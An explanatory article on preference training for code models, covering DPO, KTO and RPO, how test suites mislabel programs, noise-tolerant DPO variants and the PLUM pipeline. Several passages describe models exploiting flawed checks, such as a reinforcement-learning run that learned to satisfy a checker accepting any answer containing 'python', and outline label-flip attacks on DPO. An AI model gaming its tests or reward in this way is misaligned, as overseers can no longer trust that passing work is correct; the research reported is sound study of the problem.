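# Preference Data for Code Generation: Why Reliable Pairs Are Scarce and How They Are Made

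## How a code model learns from pairs of programs

A code model is a language model that writes computer programs from instructions in ordinary language. Developers first train it to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of web pages and source files, then train it on a much smaller set of programming tasks with good answers. Many then add preference training, in which the model gets two programs for the same task and a label showing which is better. Collections of these labelled pairs are called preference data. A code model can write as many programs as anyone wants, but reliable labels are scarce, and most of the methods in this field are ways of dealing with that scarcity.

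### What supervised fine-tuning leaves out

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce good example answers. For an instruction x and a good program c, training minimizes the loss −log π(c | x), where π(c | x) is the probability that the model writes exactly c in reply to x. The examples may come from people, a stronger model or the model itself. In the last case, called rejection-sampling fine-tuning, developers sample several answers from the model, run a check and keep the ones that pass. In all three cases, the training data contains no wrong programs labeled as wrong.

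Fine-tuning a model only on correct programs can also make wrong programs more probable. When Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, on correct programs in *CodeDPO*, the probability of wrong programs rose too. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, found the same effect in mathematics with a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, where wrong solutions ended up nearly as probable as right ones. A plausible reason is that a wrong program usually shares its function name, its loop and most of its lines with a right one. Training that makes the right program more probable therefore does the same for the similar wrong one, and the SFT loss has no term that lowers the wrong program's probability.

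Training on pairs could improve a model considerably, because a model that fails a task on its first attempt can often solve it with more attempts. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, reported that OpenAI's early code model Codex solved 28.8% of their test problems with one attempt and 70.2% with a hundred.

### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

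A preference pair consists of two answers to the same programming task, one marked chosen (better) and one marked rejected (worse). *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) divides the qualities that can make code better into those with a verifiable best answer (correctness, security, and freedom from "code smells", which are signs of deeper problems) and those without one (efficiency, complexity, and conciseness). Correctness comes first in most of the work because a tidy program with the wrong output is of little use.

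The older way to learn from pairs takes two steps. Developers train a reward model, a separate model that scores answers, until chosen answers score above rejected ones. They then use reinforcement learning to move the main model towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting away from its starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without the reward model. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), rests on a short piece of algebra:

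1. Assume that the probability of preferring one answer to another is σ(difference between their scores), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. This is the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons.
2. The reinforcement-learning problem with its penalty has an exact solution. The best model takes the starting model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by e^(score/β) and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.
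3. Solving this for the score gives β times the logarithm of (new probability / old probability), plus a term that depends only on the task.
4. Two answers to the same task share that last term, so it cancels when one subtracts their scores. Only the model's own probabilities remain.

For one pair, with chosen program c and rejected program r, the loss is

DPO loss = −log σ(β·Δc − β·Δr)

Δc = log π(c | x) − log πref(c | x)

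Δr = log π(r | x) − log πref(r | x)

Here π is the model in training and πref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from the start of training, normally after SFT. Δc measures how much training has raised the log-probability of the chosen program, and Δr measures the same for the rejected program. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes DPO as widening the gap between the two.

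At the start of training, π and πref are identical, so Δc and Δr are both 0 and the loss is −log σ(0) = −log 0.5 = 0.693. If training then raises the chosen program's log-probability by 2 and lowers the rejected one's by 3, the model becomes about seven times as likely to write the chosen program and about one-twentieth as likely to write the rejected one. With β = 0.1, the loss falls to −log σ(0.1 × 2 + 0.1 × 3) = −log σ(0.5), or about 0.474. With β = 0.5, the same shift would lower the loss to 0.079, leaving little to gain from moving further, so a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference.

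The loss depends only on the difference of 5. If the chosen program had fallen by 1 and the rejected one by 6, the loss would still be 0.474, even though the model would be less likely to write the correct program. In practice, DPO often does lower the chosen answer's probability.

Each training step pushes the probability of the chosen program up and that of the rejected one down. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) splits the DPO loss into these two components. The size of the step depends on a weight, σ(β·Δr − β·Δc), which is 0.5 at the start and 0.378 in the example above. It rises towards 1 when training has favoured the rejected program over the chosen one. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weight can cause the model to degenerate.

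For code, the weight causes a problem when a label is wrong. If the "rejected" program is actually correct, the weight on the update that makes it less likely grows as the model comes to favour it. Pairs on which the model and the label disagree therefore get the largest updates, and some of those pairs will be mislabelled.

### Two variants: KTO and RPO

Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) removes the need for pairs. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, built it on prospect theory, the account by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky of how people value gains and losses against a reference point. Each training example is a single answer marked good or bad:

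KTO loss = λ − λ·σ(β·(Δ − z)) for a good answer, and λ − λ·σ(β·(z − Δ)) for a bad one

Δ is the same log-ratio as in DPO. The reference point z measures how far the model as a whole has drifted from the reference model, and λ is a weight that developers can set separately for good and bad answers. A good answer lowers the loss only to the extent that its probability rises by more than this overall drift. With λ = 1, β = 0.1 and z = 0, both kinds of answer start at a loss of 0.5. The loss falls to 0.450 for a good answer with Δ = 2, and to 0.426 for a bad answer with Δ = −3.

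KTO suits code well because tests label each program as passing or failing without comparing it to another. If all the programs sampled for a task pass, or all fail, they provide no pair for DPO but can still be used as examples for KTO. KTO also tolerates an imbalance between good and bad examples. When training a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90% of the good examples, raised the weight λ on the remaining ones to 13.33, and still beat DPO.

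KTO also differs in that an example's influence shrinks towards zero as Δ moves far from z in either direction, so a "good" answer to which the model now assigns a very low probability has little effect. This protects against wrong labels but also neglects hard examples whose labels are right. Most of this evidence comes from chat data, and it did not automatically carry over to programming. In one comparison, KTO scored 53.5% on school mathematics against 40.0% for DPO, but only 30.9% against 30.1% on a set of 164 programming problems, a difference of about one problem.

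The other variant, RPO, keeps the pairs and adds an SFT term on the chosen answer:

RPO loss = DPO loss − α·log π(c | x)

where α sets how much the added term counts. The name stands for Regularized Preference Optimization and comes from Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*. They explain the need for the extra term with a toy case. Let there be only three possible answers, A, B and C, and a single pair in which A beats B. DPO reaches its lowest loss once B has probability zero, however much probability A has. The rest may go to C, which no one has labelled and which may be the worst of the three. The added term rewards probability on A itself and closes that gap.

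Pang and colleagues arrived at nearly the same loss, but they divide the SFT term by the length of the answer. (In their "Iterative RPO", RPO stands for Reasoning Preference Optimization instead.) After one round of training on the same pairs, their model scored 73.1% on school mathematics with the SFT term and 61.8% without it. Zhang and colleagues adopted this form of the loss for code to make training more stable.

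### Whose programs go into the pairs

On-policy data are answers sampled from the model being trained. Off-policy data come from other models or from people. The original DPO recipe samples both answers from the reference model, so it begins on-policy, but as the model changes, the pairs no longer represent the answers it would give. To keep the pairs current, Pang and colleagues trained in four rounds and sampled 30 new solutions per problem from the latest model before each round. Online DPO generates new pairs during training and uses a reward model to rank them. *CodeDPO* is off-policy. It had one large model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2, write 15 programs per task, then used the resulting pairs to train several smaller models.

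On-policy pairs contain the model's own mistakes, which matters because training it to avoid errors it would never make achieves little. Off-policy pairs only need to be made once, and they can include correct programs for tasks the model cannot yet solve. When the model that wrote the pairs is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues advise first running SFT on the chosen answers to bring the reference model closer to the data.

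### Why reliable pairs are scarce

Many chatbot users say which of two replies they prefer. Comparable data for code is scarce because a label has to reflect whether the program works, and *DSTC* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) identifies this shortage as a main obstacle to training beyond SFT.

Finding that out by reading takes skill and time. Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, had 18 software developers compare pairs of short programs, with three developers on each pair. Each judgement averaged 7.8 minutes. Three judgements cost about $6.10 per pair, assuming California's minimum wage, which few experienced programmers would accept. The majority vote scored 84.9% on correctness, 74.9% on speed and 59.7% on security. On security, the developers rated most pairs as equal, and a tie earned half a point. None reported low confidence.

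Learning is difficult partly because a very small edit can turn a correct program into a wrong one. One of Chen and colleagues' problems asks for the sum of the odd numbers in even positions of a list, counting from zero. The one-line solution contains the condition `i % 2 == 0`, and for the list 5, 8, 7, 1 it returns 12. Changing the 0 to a 1 makes the program use the odd positions instead, and it returns 1. Two correct programs may also have hardly a line in common. Similarity to a known solution is therefore a poor guide to correctness, and Chen and colleagues found that BLEU, a standard measure of text overlap, gave heavily overlapping scores to right and wrong programs.

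Running the program is an alternative, but it needs tests, and most programming instructions come without any. In *ACECODER*, Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found that the largest existing dataset with tests held about 25,000 problems, copied from competition websites that earlier training had already used heavily. They made their own dataset, and their losses show how hard this is. They began with 124,006 Python questions. A language model rewrote each question and proposed around 20 tests for it, many of them wrong. A stronger model then wrote a solution to each question. They deleted every test that this solution failed and every question left with fewer than five tests, which reduced the set to 87,149 questions.

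They next sampled 16 programs per question. They formed a pair only when the chosen program passed more than 80% of the tests and the rejected one passed at least one, with a gap of more than 40 percentage points between them. Only 46,618 questions produced any pairs, but these gave about 307,000 in total. Even then, a chosen program could fail a few of its tests. But labelling that many pairs by hand would be worse. At the rates that Liu, Nguyen and colleagues measured, it would take about 120,000 working hours and cost about $1.9 million. Some code is impractical to run because it is a fragment or needs particular hardware or exact versions of other software.

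Labels come from five main sources. Supplied tests come with the task, usually from a competition or a textbook-style exercise, and are few. Generated tests are written by a language model, in any quantity, and can be wrong. AI judges are language models that assess code by reading it, without running it. In the 2024 comparison by Liu, Nguyen and colleagues, the best judge scored 68.9% on correctness, while models of up to 12 billion parameters did little better than chance. Repair histories record a program before and after a change, on the assumption that the later version is better. The same team turned 22,469 such changes into 20,641 pairs. Finally, developers can pick the program they prefer, sometimes after running it, as in *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo and colleagues, 2025). Their choices need not concern correctness. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, Mokhova,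 Dutta and colleagues (2026) collected the views of 73 experts on 2,944 pairs that were meant to differ only in matters such as commenting and readability.

### The benchmarks and what their scores mean

Researchers compare the resulting models on a few public benchmarks. The usual score is pass@1, the share of tasks for which a model's first program passes all the benchmark's tests. Some researchers score the model's single most probable answer, while others sample many answers per task and average the results. Chen and colleagues sampled 200 programs per task and estimated the chance that at least one of k randomly picked programs is correct. For k = 1, this estimate is the fraction of the 200 that passed.

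HumanEval, which Chen and colleagues released in 2021, has 164 hand-written problems, each asking for one Python function, with an average of 7.7 tests per problem. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) introduced MBPP ("Mostly Basic Programming Problems"), which has 974 short Python tasks for beginners, with three tests each. Of these tasks, 500 are set aside for testing. HumanEval+ (164 tasks) and MBPP+ (378 tasks) add many more tests to catch subtle bugs that the originals miss.

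The tasks in BigCodeBench require programs that call a wide range of existing software libraries. The "complete" version describes each task in a structured comment inside the code, and the "instruct" version describes it in plain language. A hard subset contains 148 tasks. LiveCodeBench takes its problems from programming contests and adds new ones with each release, so the number of tasks depends on the version.

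HumanEval and the hard part of BigCodeBench are so small that a single task changes the score by 0.6 percentage points on the first and 0.7 on the second. A gain of one or two points may mean that the model solved only two or three more tasks.

By early 2025, models had little room left to improve on HumanEval. In the comparison by Zeng and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 92.7% on it and 87.2% on HumanEval+, while Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open model small enough to run on a single graphics card, scored 91.5% and 86.0%. Harder benchmarks still separated models. GPT-4o scored 25.0% on BigCodeBench's hard tasks when they were described in plain language, and 43.6% on version 4 of LiveCodeBench, where the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 scored 63.5%. Much stronger models have since replaced all of these. Most experiments on preference pairs used even smaller and older models, so their scores don't show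 what AI can do now, but they are still useful for comparing two ways of training the same model.

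## How often test results mislabel code

The benchmarks above, like most preference labels for code, treat a program as correct if it passes its tests. Each test pairs an input with an expected output, and a program passes a suite of tests if it gives the expected output every time. But a suite covers only a few of the possible inputs, and some of the expected outputs may be wrong.

### How a test suite produces a wrong label

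A false pass is wrong code that passes its tests. Suppose a program meant to find the largest number in a list starts with 0 and replaces it whenever it finds a larger one. It correctly returns 9 for the list 3, 9, 2, but returns 0 instead of −1 for the list −4, −1. If no test uses a list of only negative numbers, the program passes and may enter the training data as a chosen answer. *SWE-ABS* (2026) calls it a coverage gap when no test runs the faulty code, and a semantic blind spot when a test runs it but doesn't check for the error.

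A false fail is correct code that fails a test. This can happen because the test's expected answer is wrong. If someone writes −4 as the largest of −4 and −1, every correct program fails that test. It can also happen when a task has several valid answers. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of ordering jobs when some must come before others. With n jobs there can be up to n! valid orders, and a test that stores only one of them fails programs that print another. If the test's input contains jobs that wait for each other in a cycle, no valid order exists, so the result doesn't show whether the program is correct.

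Time limits can cause tests to pass wrong code or fail correct code. He, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *HARDTESTGEN*, describe a task on a tree of n linked points, in which a program must add up the distances from every point to the root. A slow program retraces each path separately. Paths in a random tree are short, so it finishes in time, but on a tree that forms one long chain its work grows with n². If the tests include no such chain, the slow program passes, although the original contest would have failed it. Timeouts accounted for 30.0% of the wrong programs that three language models wrote, compared with 14.9% of those that people wrote. Correct code fails when the limit is too tight for the machine.

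Sometimes the software that runs the tests causes the wrong label. A test may fail on one operating system or Python version and pass on another. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit in which correcting the program that reads the test logs changed 79 verdicts on the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, although the tests stayed the same.

Adding tests is the usual remedy for false passes. Wu and colleagues point out that if a program must pass every test, more tests can only shrink the set of passing programs or leave it unchanged. Added tests therefore cannot create a false pass, but each one with a wrong expected output creates false fails.

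Audits measure these errors in different ways. The false-pass rate is the share of wrong programs that pass, and the false-fail rate is the share of correct programs that fail. Precision is the share of passing programs that are correct, and it depends on the model as well as the tests. For example, a suite might have a false-pass rate of 20% and a false-fail rate of 10%. If 40 of 100 sampled programs are correct, then 36 correct and 12 wrong ones pass, and precision is 75%. If only 10 are correct, then 9 correct and 18 wrong ones pass, and precision drops to 33% with the same tests.

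### Short functions and contest problems

In 2023, EvalPlus, the project behind HumanEval+ and MBPP+, expanded HumanEval's tests 80-fold. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reports that models' scores fell as a result, and the largest drops ranged from 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on the number of attempts. Errors also turned up in 11% of HumanEval's own reference solutions.

More recent work on MBPP suggests that such figures overstate the number of bugs. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) sampled 16 programs per task from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Of the programs that passed MBPP's few original tests, 15.3% failed the extra tests in MBPP+ (about 105 per task). Zhang then trained the model by reinforcement learning with the original tests as the reward, and examined all 2,821 rewarded answers that failed the extra tests. Only 47.6% were judged wrong. Many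 of the others failed because an extra test was faulty, an input broke the task's rules or the task left a convention unspecified. The share judged wrong had been 68.8% under the first version of the checking rules, and it fell as the reviewer accepted more of these reasons for failure. For two other small models, the share was 45.4% and 62.8%.

Contest problems show both errors on a larger scale. CodeContests, a widely used training set, lacks most of the contests' own tests because organisers keep them private, so its makers produced new inputs by altering existing ones. Wang and colleagues ran 1.72 million past submissions with known verdicts against these tests, covering 10,166 problems. On more than 4,000 problems, at least 90% of the correct submissions failed. One cause was invalid input, since only 67.1% of the generated tests met their problem's input rules. The other was that problems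 with several valid answers lacked special checkers. The team had language models write an input generator, an input validator and, where needed, an answer checker for each problem. The new set had a quarter as many tests, but over 80% more problems met the same accuracy thresholds.

He and colleagues looked at how errors change with difficulty. They sampled ten programs per problem from each of three models on 1,253 problems and got the true verdicts from official tests or by submitting the programs to the contest site. The results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, in percent, were:

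| Tests | Precision, easiest problems | Precision, hardest problems | Precision, average | Correct programs that pass, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 92.6 | 10.8 | 51.6 | 86.0 |
| TACO (another training set) | 96.4 | 17.8 | 61.0 | 79.0 |
| Inputs written directly by GPT-4o | 88.3 | 8.0 | 42.4 | 92.3 |
| HardTests (the team's own) | 95.2 | 55.9 | 79.2 | 91.7 |

On the hardest problems, about nine in ten of the programs that passed the CodeContests tests were wrong. When GPT-4o wrote the programs, the tests' average precision was 84.7%, mainly because more of its programs were correct to begin with. HardTests adds inputs designed to break typical flawed solutions and takes its expected outputs from human-written solutions that agree. Generating its tests cost about $0.23 per problem.

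In the study by He and colleagues, 86% of correct programs pass the CodeContests tests, but Wang and colleagues found thousands of problems on which almost none do. The choice of problems probably explains much of the difference. He and colleagues used problems that had survived their own filtering, and rebuilt the tests for about half of them from the published method. They also pooled programs across problems, and most of the correct programs from a small model solve easy problems.

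Official contest tests also miss bugs. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) used an AI agent to write new tests for 106 problems from the Japanese site AtCoder, and confirmed that 589 accepted submissions were buggy. *AetherCode* (2025) reports that its tests correctly classify every solution it collected. That is a high standard, but it doesn't show how the tests would handle mistakes nobody has submitted yet.

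### Tests written by language models

A developer who has only a task description must generate both the input and the expected output of each test. The output is harder to get right, because finding it means solving the task. In *Nexus* (2025), GPT-4.1-nano wrote tests for seven benchmarks. On six of them, 80% to 91% of the faulty tests had wrong expected outputs, and the rest had bad inputs.

*Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) measured how often small models write the correct expected output for a test. It kept only inputs on which all the available accepted programs agreed, which should favour the models. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B matched the agreed output 44.2% of the time on one set of tasks and 27.8% on another. The newer Qwen3.5-9B matched it 58.9% and 50.1% of the time. Every expected output matched in between 2.5% and 11.5% of test suites. A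 test generator designed to find bugs did better in *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026), where 75.6% of 1,039 checkable tests were valid on one dataset and 70.8% of 541 on another.

Even 75.6% is far too low if a program has to pass every test. If each of ten tests independently had that chance of being valid, a correct program would pass all ten only 6% of the time. At 95% validity, it would do so 60% of the time. This helps explain why Zeng and colleagues filtered their generated tests and still required a chosen program to pass only 80% of them. But when Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CodeScaler*, built pairs from 24,000 problems with verified tests, they got better reward models by requiring chosen programs to pass every test than by using the 80% threshold.

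Of 14,320 generated unit tests in *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026), 10.0% did not compile, 7.5% were placeholders, and 4.4% (623 tests) had a wrong expected value. The wrong values do more harm to labels, because a developer can discard a test that doesn't compile, while a test with a wrong value runs normally and fails correct code. Passing tests is also weak evidence of correctness when the same model wrote both the code and the tests. Liu and colleagues had a much larger model check the answers in one such dataset, and it judged only 48% correct.

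### Repairs to real software

SWE-bench tests whether a model can repair real software. Each task contains a problem report from one of 12 open-source Python projects, and hidden tests written by professional developers check that the repair works and breaks nothing else. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), three experts reviewed each of 1,699 tasks to select the 500 in SWE-bench Verified.

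Incorrect code often passes its tests. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) explains that the benchmark runs only the test files that the original developers changed with their repair, so it can miss damage elsewhere. Wu and colleagues report that of the study's 877 passing repairs by three AI systems, 68 (7.8%) failed when the researchers ran all the developers' tests. Automatically generated tests showed that 260 of the 877 behaved differently from the developers' repair, including 215 that the full set of tests had not caught. Different behaviour may still be legitimate. The researchers inspected 77 of these cases by hand and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, but could not decide on the other 51.

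Two audits from 2026 found higher rates with tests designed to expose mistakes. *SWE-Proof* rejected 26.8% of previously passing repairs, but some of these may be valid alternatives because it counted any new test that the developers' repair passed and the AI's failed. *SWE-ABS* used stricter tests and rejected 2,184 of 11,041 previously passing repairs, or 19.8%. Before that count, it corrected or removed new tests in 53 of the 500 tasks because they depended on incidental details of the developers' repair.

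Labels from generated tests are even less reliable. In another experiment that Wu and colleagues describe, AI-written repairs that passed AI-written tests were then run on the benchmark's hidden tests. Of these, 50 of 229 repairs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet (21.8%) and 58 of 176 by GPT-4o (33.0%) failed. When the models revised their code in response to the generated tests, more repairs passed those tests, but the share of passing repairs that failed the hidden tests rose to 25.5% for Claude and 35.9% for GPT-4o.

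The main evidence for false fails is OpenAI's audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the tasks had serious flaws in the tests or the description. In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation. For example, one task's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct repair that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description. The 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model kept failing. The flawed tasks number about 82, or 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks, which is a minimum because nobody reviewed the rest this way.

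OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI agents supervised by researchers judged 27.4% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks broken, while human engineers judged 34.1% broken. The two groups disagreed most about tests that let incomplete repairs pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

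### What error rates do to pairs

A wrong label on one program can spoil a pair in more than one way, and the damage is easy to work out. Take the suite from before, with a false-pass rate of 20% and a false-fail rate of 10%, and 100 programs of which 40 are correct. Then 48 programs pass (36 correct, 12 wrong) and 52 fail (4 correct, 48 wrong). Pairing a random pass with a random fail gives:

- Rightly ordered: 36/48 × 48/52 = 69.2%
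- Tied, both wrong: 12/48 × 48/52 = 23.1%
- Tied, both correct: 36/48 × 4/52 = 5.8%
- Reversed: 12/48 × 4/52 = 1.9%

This assumes that errors are independent and that every wrong program has the same chance of passing, and every correct one the same chance of failing, regardless of the task or the other program in the pair.

A reversed pair requires a wrong program to pass and a correct one to fail, so it is rare. If a is the false-pass rate and b the false-fail rate, the ratio of reversed to rightly ordered pairs is ab / ((1 − a)(1 − b)). Here that is 0.02/0.72, or 1 to 36, regardless of how many of the programs are correct. Reversed and rightly ordered pairs are equally common when a + b = 1, and the error rates on some CodeContests problems are about that high. Where 90% of correct programs fail and 10% of wrong ones pass, an untied pair is as likely to be reversed as rightly ordered.

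Task difficulty determines which error does more harm. The next table shows the percentage of correctly ordered pairs with the original error rates, then with one of them cut by ten points.

| Programs that are correct | Original rates | False-pass rate cut from 20% to 10% | False-fail rate cut from 10% to 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32.9 | 49.4 | 35.7 |
| 40% | 69.2 | 79.8 | 76.9 |
| 80% | 63.2 | 67.4 | 95.2 |

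On hard tasks most programs are wrong, so even a modest false-pass rate means that many of the chosen programs are wrong. On easy tasks false fails are the bigger problem, because many of the few programs that fail are actually correct. Developers who want pairs for problems the model can't yet solve reliably should therefore worry more about missing tests than about wrong ones. False passes also did more harm in a reinforcement learning experiment on code that Gupta and Joshi cite. With the same combined error rate of 70%, models scored 14.6 when most errors were false passes and 16.0 when most were false fails, compared with 20.8 with clean labels.

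Real errors cluster by task. Zhang split 250 training tasks by whether the first sample included any programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. On the 77 tasks where it did, 45.9% of rewarded answers failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the other 173. Suppose that half of the tasks have double the example's error rates, making them 40% and 20%, and the other half have no errors. With one pair per task, the share of correctly ordered pairs rises slightly, to 73.4%, but the share of reversed pairs doubles to 3.9%. Among the tasks with errors, fewer than half of the pairs are correctly ordered.

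### What bad pairs do to the DPO gradient

DPO treats all of these pairs alike. For one pair, the gradient of its loss is

−β·w·(∇log π(c | x) − ∇log π(r | x))

where w is the weight introduced earlier, σ(β·Δr − β·Δc). In a reversed pair c is the wrong program, so a training step undoes what a good pair teaches. At the start all the weights are equal, and one reversed pair cancels one similar good pair. Later the balance shifts. Suppose the model has come to favour correct programs, so that the gap between their log-ratios and those of wrong programs is 20. With β = 0.1, w is 0.12 for a good pair and 0.88 for a reversed one, which now pulls more than seven times as hard. With 36 good pairs to each reversed one, the two would balance at a gap of about 36, if all the pairs taught the same distinction.

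A tied pair has no correct order to learn. When both programs are wrong, DPO raises the probability of one bug relative to another, and when both are correct, it pushes a good program down. If the labels in ties were random, the two possible orders would cancel out at first and later pull the gap between the programs back towards zero. This would slow learning without pushing the model in the wrong direction. In the example, the average push from wrong code towards correct code would start at 67% of the strength it would have with perfect labels (69.2% minus 1.9%).

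When the two programs in a pair are both wrong or both correct, test suites still order them systematically. If both are wrong, the chosen program is always the one whose bug the tests miss, so across many such pairs the model learns to prefer code with those bugs. These pairs may still do some good, since a program that passes weak tests is often closer to correct than one that fails them. Pairs of correct programs are less useful. For example, if a test expects the wrong output for an empty list, every program that handles empty lists correctly ends up on the rejected side.

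### Noise-tolerant versions of DPO

Several variants of DPO try to allow for wrong labels. Most of them assume that someone has flipped each pair at random with a known probability ε. Write L(c, r) for the ordinary DPO loss and L(r, c) for the loss with the two programs swapped. Conservative DPO, which Mitchell proposed in 2023, applies label smoothing:

conservative loss = (1 − ε)·L(c, r) + ε·L(r, c)

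*Provably Robust DPO* (2024) subtracts the swapped loss instead:

robust loss = [(1 − ε)·L(c, r) − ε·L(r, c)] / (1 − 2ε)

When the robust loss is averaged over flipped and unflipped copies of the same pair, the swapped terms cancel, leaving the ordinary loss on the true order. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the robust loss reduces to plain DPO at ε = 0 and breaks down at ε = 0.5, where the labels carry no information.

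With ε = 0.1, conservative DPO widens the gap β·Δc − β·Δr on a single pair until it reaches log 9, or about 2.2, and narrows it beyond that point. Robust DPO keeps widening the gap however large it gets. It pushes harder than plain DPO on every pair, including the flipped ones, and relies on the errors averaging out over the dataset.

Random label flips hurt plain DPO. In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), its accuracy at picking the better of two answers fell from 63.6% with no added flips to 55.2% with 40% of the labels flipped. The paper's variant, Dr. DPO, gives less weight to pairs with a high loss. It scored 66.2% and 58.8% under the same two conditions, ahead of conservative and robust DPO. Its lead with no added flips suggests that the original labels already contained errors.

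This model of noise fits test errors poorly. It covers reversals, which make up 2% of the pairs in the worked example, but not ties, which make up 29%. It also assumes that errors average out, whereas a weak test passes the same wrong program every time. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, come somewhat closer by assuming an attacker who picks which labels to flip. They show that in a simplified, log-linear model, each flip shifts the gradient by an amount that stays fixed throughout training, because the weights on the two possible orders always add up to 1. Their defence removes or downweights the pairs with the largest possible shift, which are those whose two answers differ most in the features the model uses. A subtle bug may leave two programs looking almost identical, so this defence would probably keep such a pair.

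Reinforcement learning experiments offer better evidence on repeated errors. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) flipped unit-test results at random, and Gupta and Joshi report that flips affecting up to 15% of groups of answers lowered scores by less than two points. They acknowledge that the experiment leaves out persistent blind spots. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) deliberately added them. When the checker accepted any answer to an arithmetic task that contained the word "python", accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When the false pass occurred only 80% of the time, training slowed greatly but did not collapse completely, and at 50% the model did not exploit it at all.

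Naturally occurring errors can do much less harm. Zhang trained one copy of the small Qwen model on MBPP's original tests and another on the extra ones. After 400 steps, their scores on new tasks differed by 0.2 points, and the wrong programs that earned rewards were mostly of kinds the model had already produced before training. That result may not apply to DPO, which reuses the same fixed pairs instead of sampling new programs. Among the groups of eight answers in which at least one passed the original tests, 11.9% had no passing answer that also passed the extra tests. Where those failures were real bugs, a developer could build only tied or reversed pairs from such a group.

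A single ε for the whole dataset also hides how much the error rate varies between tasks. Zhang's first check, which used 16 programs per task and no training, ranked the tasks by error rate in a similar order to the one later found in training (a rank correlation of 0.80). The check needs a second, stronger test suite for at least a sample of the tasks. A developer who has one could write better tests for the tasks with the highest error rates, or drop those tasks, before building any pairs.

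## Tests written by a stronger model (PLUM)

When instructions come without tests, a developer can have a stronger model write the tests, then use them to label a smaller model's programs. *PLUM* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2024) did this, using OpenAI's GPT-4 to write the tests and training open models of around seven billion parameters.

### From an instruction to labelled programs

PLUM has five steps:

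1. GPT-4 reads an instruction and writes an analysis, a reference solution, starter code that fixes the function's name and inputs, and a set of tests, all in one response.
2. The reference solution runs against the tests. If it fails, the team drops both.
3. The model in training writes 20 programs for the instruction (50 for one of the three datasets).
4. The team removes programs that have syntax errors or do not run, and tests the rest. Programs that pass every test become chosen answers, and programs that fail at least one become rejected answers.
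5. If no program passes every test, the team discards the instruction.

For DPO, PLUM randomly pairs chosen and rejected programs written for the same instruction. For KTO, it uses all of the programs. The learner trains only on its own programs, not on GPT-4's reference solutions, so GPT-4 affects it only through the labels.

### What the consistency check can catch

The second step removes many instructions. The instructions came from OSS-Instruct (tasks that GPT-3.5 wrote after seeing pieces of open-source code), ShareGPT (conversations that people had with ChatGPT) and Evol-Instruct (tasks that a language model made more complicated). GPT-4's solution passed the tests GPT-4 had written 63.8% of the time on OSS-Instruct, 45.7% on ShareGPT and 42.4% on Evol-Instruct. The remaining instructions had three to five tests each on average.

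When a solution fails its tests, the solution, the tests or both are wrong. Passing is much weaker evidence that both are right, because they rest on one reading of the instruction and GPT-4 writes the tests with its solution already in view. Suppose the instruction asks for the second-largest number in a list. For 5, 5, 3 the answer could be 5 or 3, depending on whether repeats count. If GPT-4's solution counts repeated numbers only once, its tests will probably expect 3 as well. The solution then passes, and the tests reject every program that returns 5. The solution and tests may also both overlook lists with only one element, and then programs that crash on such a list pass.

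The check therefore catches slips better than misunderstandings. If GPT-4 misreads a tenth of the instructions, and its solutions match its tests equally often whether or not it has misread, then a tenth of the tests that pass the check still reflect a misreading.

Several independent attempts might expose some of these errors. The team requested three responses per instruction, and six for Evol-Instruct. But they set the temperature to 0, which makes a model output the most probable token at each step, so the responses to each instruction were probably near-copies.

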